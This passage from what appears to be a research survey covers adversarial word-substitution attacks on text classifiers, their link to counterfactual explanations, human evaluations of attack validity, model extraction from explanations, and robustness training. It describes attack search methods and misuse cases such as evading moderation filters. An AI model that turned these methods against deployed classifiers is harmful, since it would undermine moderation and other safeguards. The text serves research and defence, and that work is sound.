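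Ranking the words in advance saves queries but can lower an attack's success rate, as the bottom row of the table shows. The search in that row tests every replacement for every word, makes the best swap and starts again. For W words with T replacements each, its queries grow in proportion to W²T, while those of a ranked search grow in proportion to WT. On the long Yelp reviews with HowNet, it used ten times as many queries as the deletion ranking and raised the success rate by one point. On the short MR sentences, it used fewer than four times as many and gained 25 points. On SNLI, whose texts are also short, Yoo and colleagues found that the ranking did not justify the queries it used. They recommend ranking the words when time is short or the texts are long. Otherwise they prefer methods that keep several candidate texts at once, such as beam search.

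Studies of single attacks mostly report moderate gains from ranking. *LimeAttack* (2023) uses LIME to rank words when attacking classifiers that return only a label. With a budget of 1,000 queries, replacing this ranking with a random order lowered the attack's success by 9% on MR and 6% on SST2, changed more words and used more queries. In *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021), a random order lowered success by 7% and raised the share of changed words by 6%, but used fewer queries. Both outcomes fit the calculation above, in which a ranking saves queries only if there are few good places to edit.

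An attacker can also try to rank the words with less work. *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* (2022) ranks words by deletion only until it has enough results from earlier attempts. A simple model then estimates from those results which words tend to appear in successful attacks. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021) argues that simple heuristics are enough, and its experiments include attacks that shuffle the words and pick replacements at random.

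### Ranking the swap instead of the word

The PWWS order did better than deletion in all four columns of the table, and by 20 points on MR. Unlike a deletion score, it accounts for the effect the best replacement for each word could have.

Testing every replacement takes many queries. With access to gradients, HotFlip's estimate can be used instead and takes less computation. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) checked the estimate's accuracy in attacks on dense retrievers, which are search systems that compare queries and passages as vectors. The estimate ranked the best replacement first only 9% of the time, but ranked it in the top ten 58% of the time. Ten words drawn at random from a vocabulary of tens of thousands would include the best one far less than 1% of the time.

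The gradient can therefore narrow down the candidates but can't reliably identify the best one, which supports the common practice of computing the exact effect of each top candidate. How much the gradient helps depends on the model. Candidates chosen by gradient worked about twice as well as random ones against some retrievers, but were hardly better against others. These percentages will probably differ for a text classifier, where the attacker usually also has to preserve meaning and grammar.

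### Word lists for language models

A language model that rewrites a whole text can ignore an importance ranking or find the important words without one. *FitCF* gives the language model worked examples and the words most important to BERT's prediction, and also tests leaving those words out. Qwen2.5-72B both wrote and judged the edits.

| Saliency score | AG News, with words | AG News, without | SST2, with words | SST2, without |
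|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 77.0% | 41.5% | 96.0% | 93.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 42.0% | 37.5% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| LIME | 45.0% | 40.7% | 96.5% | 95.5% |
| SHAP | 39.0% | 37.0% | 96.5% | 96.0% |

Removing the words hardly changes the scores on SST2, presumably because any competent reader can see which words carry the sentiment of a short sentence. On AG News, three of the four scores fall by two to five points. This is weak evidence that the words help, because the four versions differ from one another by as much without the words, when little is left to distinguish them.

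The larger loss for gradients, 35.5 points, is measured from an unusually high flip rate of 77.0%. That rate also fell, to 34.0%, when the researchers kept the words but stopped checking the worked examples with BERT. The edits were much larger with the words, at 0.99 times the length of the article against 0.36 without them, so even if the gain is real, it isn't a gain in minimal editing. The number of worked examples had a more consistent effect. With five examples instead of ten, the flip rates of all four versions fell to between 13.5% and 18.0% on AG News.

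The iFlip test with random words and the CGG results on SNLI, both described earlier, point the same way.

When the language model is itself the classifier, LIME or SHAP can be too expensive. Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, put the cost at 100 to 1,000 model calls for each prediction. They ask the model for its k most important words instead, and evaluate the answer with a measure they call the decision changing rate:

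1. Replace each of the k words in the text x with a mask.
2. Ask the same model to fill every mask with a word or short phrase that reverses the sentiment, and to leave the rest alone.
3. Have the model classify the result x″. The text scores 1 if the prediction has changed and 0 if not.

The rate is the average score over all texts, in other words the flip rate of the filled-in versions.

Tan and colleagues compared a direct request for the words with two versions in which the model first writes a counterfactual, then uses it to choose or revise the list. On 100 IMDB reviews averaging 213 words, Llama-3-70B's rate for five words was 0.72 with the direct request, and 0.75 and 0.80 with the two counterfactual versions. For GPT-4o, the rates were 0.68, 0.70 and 0.69. They conclude that counterfactuals can help, but the differences for GPT-4o amount to one or two reviews, and on short product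 reviews the version that revises its list never beat the direct request.

The evaluation did not include a baseline of random words, so it is hard to say how good a rate of 0.7 is. Any position where the model can write something decisive also scores well. If "film" is masked in the toy review, the model can fill in "masterpiece" and flip the prediction, so "film" passes the test even though its weight is zero. The decision changing rate is therefore a reasonable measure of where to edit, but a poor measure of which words caused the original prediction.

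### Does a more faithful ranking give better edits?

*FitCF* reports a strong correlation between the faithfulness of the saliency scores and the quality of the edits. If this were generally true, developers could choose a saliency method by its faithfulness alone. The evidence is a comparison of two rankings of the same four methods (gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP), one by faithfulness and one by the quality of the resulting edits. Four methods form six pairs. If C pairs are in the same order in both rankings and D are in opposite orders, Kendall's rank correlation is

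τ = (C − D) / 6

On AG News, the rankings by sufficiency and by quality agreed perfectly (τ = 1). On SST2, the paper reports notable correlations for comprehensiveness and for agreement with leave-one-out scores.

With only four methods, perfect agreement is not very surprising. Four methods can be ranked in 24 orders, so two unrelated rankings match completely about 4% of the time. Three measures of faithfulness on two datasets give at least six chances of a match. If these were independent, more than a fifth of such studies would produce at least one perfect match by luck. It also matters that different measures stood out on the two datasets.

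For Qwen2.5-72B on AG News, methods with lower comprehensiveness even tend to have higher flip rates. Gradients have the lowest comprehensiveness (0.12, against 0.53 for LIME and SHAP) and by far the highest flip rate. LIME and SHAP tie on comprehensiveness, and in four of the other five pairs, the method with lower comprehensiveness has the higher flip rate. Three of those four pairs involve the odd result for gradients, so this does not prove a negative relation either. But the paper also recommends integrated gradients over SHAP for FitCF, although SHAP had higher comprehensiveness on both datasets.

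The TIGTEC runs suggest that making the importance ranking more faithful may stop helping beyond a certain point. Bhan and colleagues treat the good results with attention weights as evidence for attention as an explanation, but the search may work well even with a mediocre ranking. A better experiment would shuffle a growing share of one good ranking and record at what point the edits become larger.

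Current evidence suggests that a roughly correct ranking is useful when the edits must stay small or the texts are long, and in those cases it often raises the flip rate too. For short texts, testing every swap works better if enough queries are available. When a language model rewrites the whole text, tests so far show no reliable benefit from the ranking.

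## When an edit explains a model and when it attacks it

In the toy review, replacing "dull" with "gripping" explains the model's prediction, while replacing it with "tedious" makes it misclassify the review. A search for the closest text across the decision boundary could return either. Wachter and colleagues concluded that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are the same thing, but Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that two properties separate them: whether the model has to be wrong about the new input, and how close that input has to be to the original.

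### True label and distance

With f for the model's prediction, c for the true label and d for distance, Freiesleben's definitions for an input x are:

counterfactual: the z with the smallest d(x, z) such that f(z) ≠ f(x)

adversarial: any z with d(x, z) < ε, f(z) ≠ f(x) and f(z) ≠ c(z)

He supports the distinction with an imaginary image classifier that is always right. For a handwritten 3, the closest image that the classifier assigns to another class might be a 9 that looks much like that 3. This 9 is a counterfactual, but the classifier has no adversarial examples because it never makes a mistake.

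Other researchers had distinguished explanations from attacks by purpose, since an explanation should make a change easy to see and an attack should hide it. Freiesleben replies that people can also request an explanation in order to deceive the system, so purpose can't determine whether an edit is an explanation or an attack. Browne and Swift instead distinguished them by the features that change, because people understand a change in income but not a change in pixel values. Text is a hard case for their proposal, because anyone can read a changed word such as "tedious", yet the change still fools the model.

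Distance is the less important of the two properties. An explanation that goes further than necessary can include changes that had no effect. Suppose a bank's model ignores gender, but the explanation for a refused loan describes an accepted applicant with a different income and gender. Gender then looks like a reason for the refusal. The unnecessary changes in MiCE's long edits cause the same problem. An attacker only needs to stay within ε, and going a little past the decision boundary can help, because adversarial examples further from the boundary transfer better to other models.

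By this strict standard, few of the edits described so far are counterfactuals, since hardly any method can guarantee that it finds the closest text. Freiesleben accepts that edits that narrowly miss the standard may still be useful explanations.

An edit can also meet both definitions. If d counts changed words, replacing "dull" with "tedious" is the smallest possible edit, so it is both a counterfactual and an adversarial example. If d measures differences in meaning, "tedious" is still closer to "dull" than "gripping" is. An edit that reverses the true label has to change the meaning considerably, but a model can misclassify a text that means almost the same as the original. The more strictly a search minimises the change in meaning, the more likely it is to find such a mistake.

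Freiesleben gives a similar reason why images have so many adversarial examples. The training data cover a tiny part of the space of possible images, so the nearest image with a different prediction probably lies where the model has learned little. Swapping in near-synonyms can move a text into such a region too, since TextFooler's replacements are mostly words the classifier has rarely seen.

### Four kinds of edit

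Edits to a text that the model classified correctly fall into four groups, depending on whether the true label changes and whether the prediction changes. The table gives P(positive) for four edits to "A dull film with superb costumes", which scores 0.38 before editing. "Boring" has a weight of −1.9 and "never" a weight of 0.

| | Prediction changes | Prediction stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **True label changes** | "dull" → "gripping" (0.96): the model follows the meaning | "dull" → "never dull" (0.38): the model misses the change |
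| **True label stays the same** | "dull" → "tedious" (0.77): adversarial example | "dull" → "boring" (0.40): the model is rightly unmoved |

Some edits are neither explanations nor attacks. Readers may disagree about how to label "A French film with superb costumes", so it may have no true label, and Freiesleben calls an input adversarial only if it has one.

The table also depends on the original prediction being correct. When MiCE changed "trips" to "tricks" in the story about the plane, the correct answer remained "only once", and the classifier switched from a wrong answer to the right one. The edit explained a mistake without causing a new one. With more than two classes, an edit can also turn a business story into a sports story that the classifier labels as science. This edit is adversarial under Freiesleben's definition, but not under the usual condition for attacks, c(z) = c(x).

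"A never dull film with superb costumes" is praise, but the toy model still predicts negative because it ignores "never". The editing loop cannot return this edit because it accepts only edits that change the prediction, and ordinary attacks miss it for the same reason. Contrast sets find such failures because people choose those edits by their true label. In the experiment by Gardner and colleagues, BERT classified the original IMDB review correctly and the edited one incorrectly in 16.0% of pairs. Because there are only two classes and the edits reversed the true label, BERT's prediction in those pairs stayed the same when it should have changed.

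Someone could also exploit such failures by changing a word or two in a comment that a moderation filter accepts, turning it into an insult that the filter might still accept. The developer could not detect this problem from successful counterfactual edits, however many they collected.

### When the two kinds of method coincide

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compare search methods and prove that some explanation methods return the same points as some attacks. They assume numerical inputs and a model that is linear, at least near x. Its score is f(x) = w·x + b, with the decision boundary at zero. In their notation, the method of Wachter and colleagues looks for the change δ that minimises

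(f(x + δ) − s)² + λ‖δ‖²

where s is the target score. (Here λ multiplies the distance, so lowering it has the effect that raising λ had in the earlier formula.) The solution is

explanation: δ = (s − f(x)) · w / (λ + ‖w‖²)

They compare it with two well-known attacks, DeepFool and an attack by Carlini and Wagner, whose solutions are

DeepFool: δ = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖²

Carlini and Wagner: δ = a · w

The constant a is the weight that the attacker gives to changing the prediction. All three methods move the input in the direction of w, which is the shortest way to a flat boundary, and they differ only in how far they go. The explanation coincides with DeepFool's result if s = 0 and λ approaches 0. It then also coincides with the second attack if a = −f(x)/‖w‖². (The paper prints a different ideal value for λ because one line of the proof loses a factor of 1/λ, but the resulting step is correct.)

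For the toy review, f(x) is −0.5 and ‖w‖² is 6, with each of the six words contributing 1. DeepFool adds 0.083 to all six embeddings and reaches the boundary. With λ = 1, the explanation method adds 0.071 to each and stops just short of it, at a score of −0.07.

When the settings don't match, Pawelczyk and colleagues limit how far apart the results can be. With x_E for the explanation, x_D for DeepFool's result and I for the identity matrix,

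‖x_E − x_D‖ ≤ ‖ (1/λ)(I − wwᵀ/(λ + ‖w‖²))(s − f(x)) + (f(x)/‖w‖²) I ‖ · ‖w‖

The bound for the other attack has −a in place of f(x)/‖w‖². No result in the experiments violated either bound, but the bounds can be very loose. In the toy example with λ = 1, the two results are 0.03 apart and the bound is 1.02. As λ approaches 0, the results converge but the bound grows without limit.

A third comparison is between C-CHVAE, which produces explanations, and NAE, which produces adversarial examples. Both search with a generative model, a network that turns points in a compressed space into realistic data. If they use the same generative model and may change every feature, they solve the same problem. Their results can then differ by at most L(r_C + r_N), where r_C and r_N are the distances at which the two searches succeeded and L limits how quickly the generative model's output can change.

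The experiments used tables of personal data, not text. One dataset, Adult, describes 48,842 people, and the model predicts whether each earns more than $50,000 a year. The other two concern bail decisions and credit applications. Pawelczyk and colleagues measured how well the methods agreed on which features to change most. For a neural network on Adult, the rank correlation was 0.92 and 0.93 between Wachter's method and the two gradient-based attacks, and 0.98 between the two generative methods. It was only 0.63 to 0.74 between a gradient-based method and a generative one. Agreement evidently depended more on how the methods search than on whether their designers meant them to explain or to attack.

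Pawelczyk and colleagues ask whether organisations that issue counterfactual explanations are tricking their own models. Their results can't settle this, because they didn't check whether the true label had changed along with the prediction. Someone whose income rises from £30,000 to £45,000 may really have become able to repay a loan, whereas an applicant in one of Freiesleben's examples tricks the model and gets the loan by claiming to have two more pets than she does. Pawelczyk and colleagues also let the explanation methods alter every feature, although explanations normally leave out those that a person can't change.

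The equivalence also holds only partly for text. No word lies 0.083 away from "dull", so every method must choose a real word, and that choice largely determines which cell of the table the edit falls into. MiCE uses an editor to generate words that fit the target label, while TextFooler searches for near-synonyms.

### What human readers make of the attacks

Published attacks are meant to produce edits like the one in the cell with "tedious". Their success rates measure how often an edit changed the prediction and also passed some automatic checks on the text. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) calls this measure fundamentally flawed because it hides how good those checks are.

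Hauser and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge individual word swaps from four attacks. For each attack, workers saw 100 pairs of text fragments with the changed word highlighted. Five workers rated each pair from 1 to 7 on whether the change preserved the meaning. Only 24% of TextFooler's swaps averaged above 5 ("Somewhat Agree"), compared with 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE. Seeing the surrounding text lowered workers' ratings of PWWS in particular, from an average of 3.83 for the two words alone to 2.70, since a WordNet synonym often belongs to another sense of the word.

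Most attacks change several words. Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid only if every swap in it is acceptable, and estimate the share of valid attacks as

P(valid) = Σ p(i) · qⁱ

where p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words and q is the share of acceptable swaps. With q = 0.24, an attack with one swap is valid 24% of the time, one with two swaps 5.8% and one with three 1.4%. Averaged over the numbers of swaps that the attacks actually made, about 4% of TextFooler's successes are valid and about 1% of BAE's, with the other two attacks in between. This is the basis for their claim that 96% to 99% of the attacks do not preserve meaning.

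The formula treats the swaps in a text as independent, which Hauser and colleagues admit is untrue. They expect the real share of valid attacks to be even lower, because readers who see several changes are less likely to accept them all. But the share could also be higher, because some texts may contain many words with good synonyms and others none. In the extreme case, all the acceptable swaps would occur together in 24% of the texts, and 24% of the attacks would be valid however many words they changed. That is the maximum if swaps are equally good in short and long attacks. The exact range of 96% to 99% is therefore doubtful, but most of the attacks still fail to preserve meaning.

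The edits may still work as adversarial examples, because the workers judged meaning, not class. "A dull film with superb scenery" differs in meaning from the original review but is still negative. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes the opposite case. If a classifier distinguishes modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the true label.

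Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 participants to label the sentiment of film and business reviews of at most 50 words. Some reviews were unedited, and others had been altered by one of nine attacks that had fooled a DistilBERT classifier.

| Attack | Swaps rated above 5 of 7 for meaning (Hauser and colleagues) | Readers who chose the original label (Dyrmishi and colleagues) |
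|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | 85.9% |
| PWWS | 13% | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | 71.1% |
| BAE | 3% | 55.4% |
| Unedited texts | | 88.8% |

The four attacks rank in the same order in both studies, but the levels differ widely. Readers gave TextFooler's texts the original label almost as often as they did unedited texts, and the difference was not statistically significant. They did little better than guessing when labelling BAE's texts, even though BAE has the strictest sentence-similarity threshold of the four.

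Over all nine attacks, readers chose the original label for 71.9% of the texts. Some of the other 28.1% may be reader error, because readers also mislabelled 11.2% of the unedited texts. If each edit either kept or reversed the true label, and readers were wrong 11.2% of the time in both cases, then about 22% of the texts were reversed, with rates of 4% for TextFooler and 43% for BAE. If some texts became ambiguous instead, more of them would have lost their original label.

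Dyrmishi and colleagues also found that changing more words made the meaning less clear but had no effect on how often readers chose the original label. If each swap carried its own risk of changing the label, readers should have chosen the original label less often for heavily edited texts. Multiplying the risks of individual swaps therefore doesn't suit judgements of sentiment, though it may suit judgements of meaning.

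TextFooler's success rate depends heavily on whether its edits must preserve a text's meaning or only its sentiment. It changed BERT's prediction on 90.5% of the Yelp reviews that Hauser and colleagues tested. About 4% of its attacks preserve meaning, and counting only those lowers the success rate to roughly 4%. Counting all those that preserve sentiment, about 96%, gives a rate of about 87%. These adjusted rates are rough because they combine results from two studies that used different texts.

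A smaller comparison supports the more generous reading for sentiment. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), 93% of the texts with which TextFooler fooled the classifier preserved the sentiment, compared with 58% of the successful texts written by people.

Sentiment is an easy label to preserve, because a bad review usually remains bad after a small edit. *AdvExpander* (2020) reports that people labelled only 71.5% of TextFooler's texts correctly on a task where the classifier compares two questions. One swap changed "mechanical engineer" to "mechanised engineer", and a change that small can give two questions different meanings.

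### Stricter checks

Morris and colleagues examined what happens when attacks have to satisfy human judges. On a scale from 1 to 5, judges gave TextFooler's edits an average of 3.28 for preserving meaning. One edit changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT changed its prediction to negative, which is arguably correct because the new wording is negative.

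They then raised TextFooler's thresholds to 0.90 for word similarity and 0.98 for sentence similarity, and added a grammar checker.

| Dataset | Meaning preserved (1–5), before | After | Success rate, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The word threshold had the largest effect. Removing it raised the success rate on MR from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing the sentence threshold raised the rate to 28.7%, and removing the grammar checker raised it to only 11.6%.

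Some of the surviving attacks are indisputably valid. BERT correctly classified "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but switched to positive when "film" became "films". The edit preserves the meaning and the correct label, so the new prediction is clearly a mistake.

Hauser and colleagues object that these thresholds also exclude many swaps that their raters accepted. The remaining 5% to 14% therefore understate how often a valid attack exists, and understate it further if a valid attack only has to preserve the label.

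Readers may also suspect that a text has been altered. Participants in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues suspected that a computer had altered 60.3% of the attack texts, compared with 21.4% of the unedited ones. Their suspicion doesn't change whether the classifier was wrong, but it matters if a person checks the text before it does any harm, or if the text has to persuade someone, as a phishing message does.

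These studies all concern word swaps against models of BERT's generation. Their percentages don't carry over to newer attacks in which a language model rewrites a whole message, because those rewrites can read more naturally and can also change more of the meaning.

### What released explanations give away

A bank that explains its refusals with counterfactuals also reveals where its model's decision boundary lies. This can help someone copy the model (model extraction) or deceive it.

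A counterfactual explanation reveals much more about a model's decision boundary than an ordinary prediction, which shows only which side of the boundary an input is on. If the model is linear and the explanation is the closest point on the boundary, one explanation is enough to reconstruct the whole boundary, because the line from the input to that point is perpendicular to the boundary. Other models require more explanations. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) used counterfactual explanations to train copies of black-box models. In tests on real-world data, the copies were accurate and agreed closely with the originals even when the attacker could make few queries.

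A simple copy can still put the boundary in the wrong place. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 and explains that £45,000 would have been enough. A copy trained on these two cases might put the boundary halfway between them, at £37,500. Asking for the closest *refused* application to the one at £45,000 would correct this, because the answer would be just below £45,000. *DualCF* (2022) presents an attack that reduces such shifts in the boundary and needs far fewer queries than earlier methods. One countermeasure it lists is to issue counterfactuals in only one direction.

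An edited text probably reveals less about a classifier than an edited loan application does, because the text can overshoot the decision boundary by an unknown amount, as TIGTEC is designed to do. But the edit also shows which words matter. Attackers normally need many queries to rank the words, and an explanation gives them part of that ranking without those queries. If the explanation is also an adversarial example, attackers can use it as it is.

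An attacker with a copy of the model could also search for adversarial texts without querying the original. It is uncertain how many of those texts would fool the original. Most of the adversarial reviews that Jin and colleagues made for one classifier failed to fool another, but those classifiers had been trained separately, and a deliberate copy should resemble its original more closely.

There are good reasons to release explanations anyway. Freiesleben repeats three from Wachter and colleagues: counterfactuals help people understand a decision, show them what to do differently and allow them to contest it. He also cites Recital 71 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which refers to a right to an explanation of automated decisions, although a recital is not binding by itself. Withholding explanations also offers limited protection, because many attacks need only the classifier's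 outputs. It makes such attacks harder, but it leaves a refused applicant, who can't send the bank hundreds of test applications, with no way to find out why they were refused.

Some precautions barely affect honest users. Most applicants want to know how to turn a refusal into an approval, so they lose almost nothing if the bank explains only refusals. *DualCF* also suggests monitoring for suspicious series of queries, which wouldn't affect them much either. It also suggests adding superfluous features to the model and its explanations to mislead attackers, but these would mislead applicants as well.

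An organisation could also check whether an edit changes the text's true label before releasing it. Telling a reviewer that "gripping" would have made the review positive is harmless, while the "tedious" edit could go to the developers instead. This would make the model harder to attack but no harder to copy, since both edits help to locate its decision boundary. It would also withhold the explanations that give people the best grounds for a complaint. For example, an applicant who learns that two more pets would have secured the loan has good reason to question the model.

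## Using the edits to make models more robust

Edited texts can also serve as training data, but the label they need depends on their meaning. Replacing "dull" with "tedious" in "A dull film with superb costumes" leaves the review negative, so adding the edited text with a negative label trains the model to keep its prediction the same (*invariance*). Replacing "dull" with "gripping" makes the review positive, so adding that version with a positive label trains the model to change its prediction (*sensitivity*).

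Let L(x, y) = −log p(y | x) be the loss on a text x with true label y. If z is a near-synonym edit of x, and x′ is a counterfactual edit with a new true label y′, training minimises

invariance: L(x, y) + L(z, y)

sensitivity: L(x, y) + L(x′, y′)

summed over all texts. In the toy model, the "tedious" review has a P(positive) of 0.77. When a developer adds it as a negative example, the derivative of the loss is 0.77 for the weight of every word in it, so the first training step lowers all six weights equally. Other reviews push "superb" back up, because most reviews that contain it are positive. Few reviews contain "tedious", and hardly any of those are positive, so its weight stays down. Once it falls below −1.5, with the other weights back where they were, the model classifies the edited review correctly.

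### Near-synonyms with the old label

The obvious way to train for invariance is adversarial training, which means attacking the training texts, adding the successful edits with their original labels and training again. It is slow and doesn't always work. Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler on all their training texts, which produced 103,026 adversarial examples for AG News and 179,335 for Yelp. Retraining on them made TextFooler less successful on AG News but slightly more successful on Yelp. They suspect that the Yelp reviews were too easy to attack, so the model learned little from the examples. The attack had changed only one or two words in 26% of the Yelp examples, compared with 11% of those for AG News.

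They therefore propose a cheaper procedure that imitates an attack without searching for successful edits:

1. For each batch of training texts, compute the gradients and select up to 40% of the words in each text, taking the most important first. Leave out stop words.
2. For each selected word w, list all the words with a cosine similarity to w above 0.5, using the same kind of word vectors as TextFooler.
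3. Draw a replacement v from the list with probability p(v) = (1 − cos(w, v)) / Σ_u (1 − cos(w, u)), where u runs over the list.
4. Add the edited batch to the original one, with the same labels, and train on both.

The formula favours the least similar words on the list because attacks also favour them. If the list for "dull" contains only "tedious" (similarity 0.6) and "boring" (0.9), the procedure picks "tedious" 80% of the time.

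| Training of BERT | AG News accuracy | TextFooler success | Hours | Yelp accuracy | TextFooler success | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 94.6% | 85.0% | 0.3 | 97.3% | 90.5% | 0.5 |
| Near-synonym edits | 94.8% | 52.4% | 5.6 | 97.1% | 29.8% | 9.1 |
| Adversarial examples collected beforehand | 94.3% | 56.2% | 45.2 | 96.7% | 95.1% | 56.9 |
| Adversarial examples generated during training | 92.8% | 34.5% | 160.3 | 95.9% | 59.5% | 107.9 |

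On AG News, generating adversarial examples during training gave the best protection, but it took almost 30 times as long as the near-synonym edits and lowered accuracy by nearly two points. On Yelp, it did worse than the near-synonym edits, though Hauser and colleagues stopped that run before it converged.

The success rates come from attacks on the retrained models, so TextFooler could exploit any new weaknesses. But the training procedure was tailored to TextFooler, using the same similarity threshold and much the same candidates. PWWS and BERT-Attack normally have no similarity threshold, but Hauser and colleagues tested the defence only against versions with one. Even with the threshold, BERT-Attack's success rate fell only from 20.7% to 18.6% on AG News, though it fell from 49.5% to 16.5% on Yelp.

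It is also unclear how much the saliency scores contribute, because the comparison includes no version that edits random words during training.

### Counterfactual edits with the new label

Sensitivity training requires someone to write texts whose true label has changed. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to revise IMDB reviews so that the opposite label applied, the text stayed coherent and nothing changed unnecessarily. Each revision took about five minutes and earned the worker $0.65. The study, which also collected similar edits to SNLI sentence pairs, cost $10,778.

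Such pairs should stop a model from relying on words that merely happen to accompany a label. Suppose that most horror films in the training data have bad reviews. A model can then learn a negative weight for "horror". If the data also contain an edited version of each review, "horror" occurs equally often with both labels. For the pair "A dull horror film" and "A gripping horror film", the toy model's sums differ by

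s(x′) − s(x) = w_gripping − w_dull

and the weight of "horror" cancels out. Only the edited words can separate the two texts.

Kaushik and colleagues trained a recurrent network on the original reviews, the revised reviews and both together:

| Training reviews | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on revised reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Revised | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

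The network trained on original reviews did little better than guessing on the revised ones. Training on both versions fixed this but improved accuracy on the original reviews by only 2.4 points, and some of that gain may be due to training on twice as many texts. BERT was much more accurate on the revised reviews. On SNLI, however, BERT's accuracy fell by more than 30 points on examples whose premise workers had revised, and training on the combined data raised that accuracy substantially.

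The same workers wrote the revised training and test reviews, following the same instructions. Later studies tested whether the benefit extends to other kinds of text, with mixed results. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that counterfactual edits improved results on texts from other sources, but no more than the same number of ordinary new examples. The edits could also make models less robust to examples designed to be difficult. Since writing an edit takes about as long as writing a new example, the paper concludes that there is no obvious value in paying for edits as training data.

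Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation. One SNLI premise describes a woman beside her two children, who are eating pizza. The hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from it. When a worker changes "eating" to "drinking", the hypothesis contradicts the premise. A model trained only on this pair learns that the verb matters and that the other words, including "two", do not. It may then miss the contradiction when another edit changes "two" to "three".

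They make the argument precise with a linear model. Each text has robust features x_r, whose relation to the label y (1 or −1) holds everywhere, and spurious features x_s, whose relation to the label may change. In the training data, x_r varies around yμ_r and x_s around yμ_s, so a model fitted to these data uses both. If the edits move *all* the robust features to the opposite class and leave x_s alone, the spurious features no longer predict the label, and the fitted model ignores them. But if the edits move only some robust features, x_r1, the remaining ones no longer predict the label either, and the model ignores those as well.

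How much harm this does depends on m = ‖μ_r1‖², which measures how much of the robust signal the edits cover. Assume that all variances around the class means are 1 and that ‖μ_r‖ = ‖μ_s‖ = 1, so m lies between 0 and 1. On test data where the spurious features carry no information, the mean squared difference from the ideal model's output is

without edits: 1/6

with incomplete edits: (1 − m) / (2(1 + m))

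Incomplete edits therefore make the model worse than no edits at all if m is below 0.5. (Joshi and He print a threshold of about 0.77, but their definitions lead to the two expressions above.)

To test this on real data, they sorted the human edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time. "Lexical" edits replace a few words, "insert" edits only add words, and "resemantic" edits replace short phrases. Each training set had 1,400 SNLI examples. The table shows accuracy on different types of edit.

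| Training data | Lexical | Insert | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Lexical edits | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Insert edits | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| Resemantic edits | 77.1% | 76.4% | 66.8% |

Training on one narrow type of edit improved accuracy on that type but usually reduced it on the others. Resemantic edits did better, presumably because replacing phrases covers many kinds of change. The problem was milder on BoolQ, where training with one type of edit mostly improved accuracy on other types too, possibly because only 683 of the 9,427 training examples were edits. Joshi and He also found that models generalised better to MNLI, a related dataset with more varied sources, when the same number of SNLI examples covered more types of edit.

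Saliency-guided editing is weak on variety, because a search that starts with the words a classifier already relies on may keep changing the same kind of word. Keeping edits minimal also limits variety. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) allowed larger, more natural rewrites that still resemble the original. Training on these rewrites improved sentiment classification on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text, and in some settings worked better than training on human edits.

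Language models now make varied edits easy to produce, and recent results depend mainly on how good the edits are. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* trains a model to judge the opinion about one aspect of a product or service. Without edits, the model had an accuracy of 87.2% and a score of 62.8% on counterfactual test pairs. Adding edits from a simple prompt raised these to 87.6% and 68.7%, and adding edits that had passed the paper's checks raised them to 88.4% and 74.6%. Edits based on a lexicon lowered accuracy to 86.8% and raised the counterfactual score only to 64.1%.

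*Macro* (2026) reports a similar pattern on two multilingual datasets. Edits that a language model wrote directly lowered accuracy by 0.8% and 2.2%, while edits from a model with extra training in writing counterfactuals raised it on both. There was little room for gains because ordinary fine-tuning had already brought most of the improvement. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) reports better results for directly written edits. On SIB200, a multilingual dataset that *Macro* also uses, they generally improved accuracy on human-written counterfactuals in all the languages tested. The two results are compatible because the first is for ordinary test texts and the second is for edited ones.

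### When the two kinds of training conflict

Invariance and sensitivity training both train a model to predict the true label, so they agree as long as every edited text is labelled correctly. They conflict when a rule assigns wrong labels. Suppose a developer requires f(z) = f(x) for every z within a distance ε of x, but the true label changes within that distance, so that c(z) ≠ c(x) for some z. A model that meets this requirement must misclassify either x or that z. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) described this problem in image classifiers as a trade-off between invariance and sensitivity.

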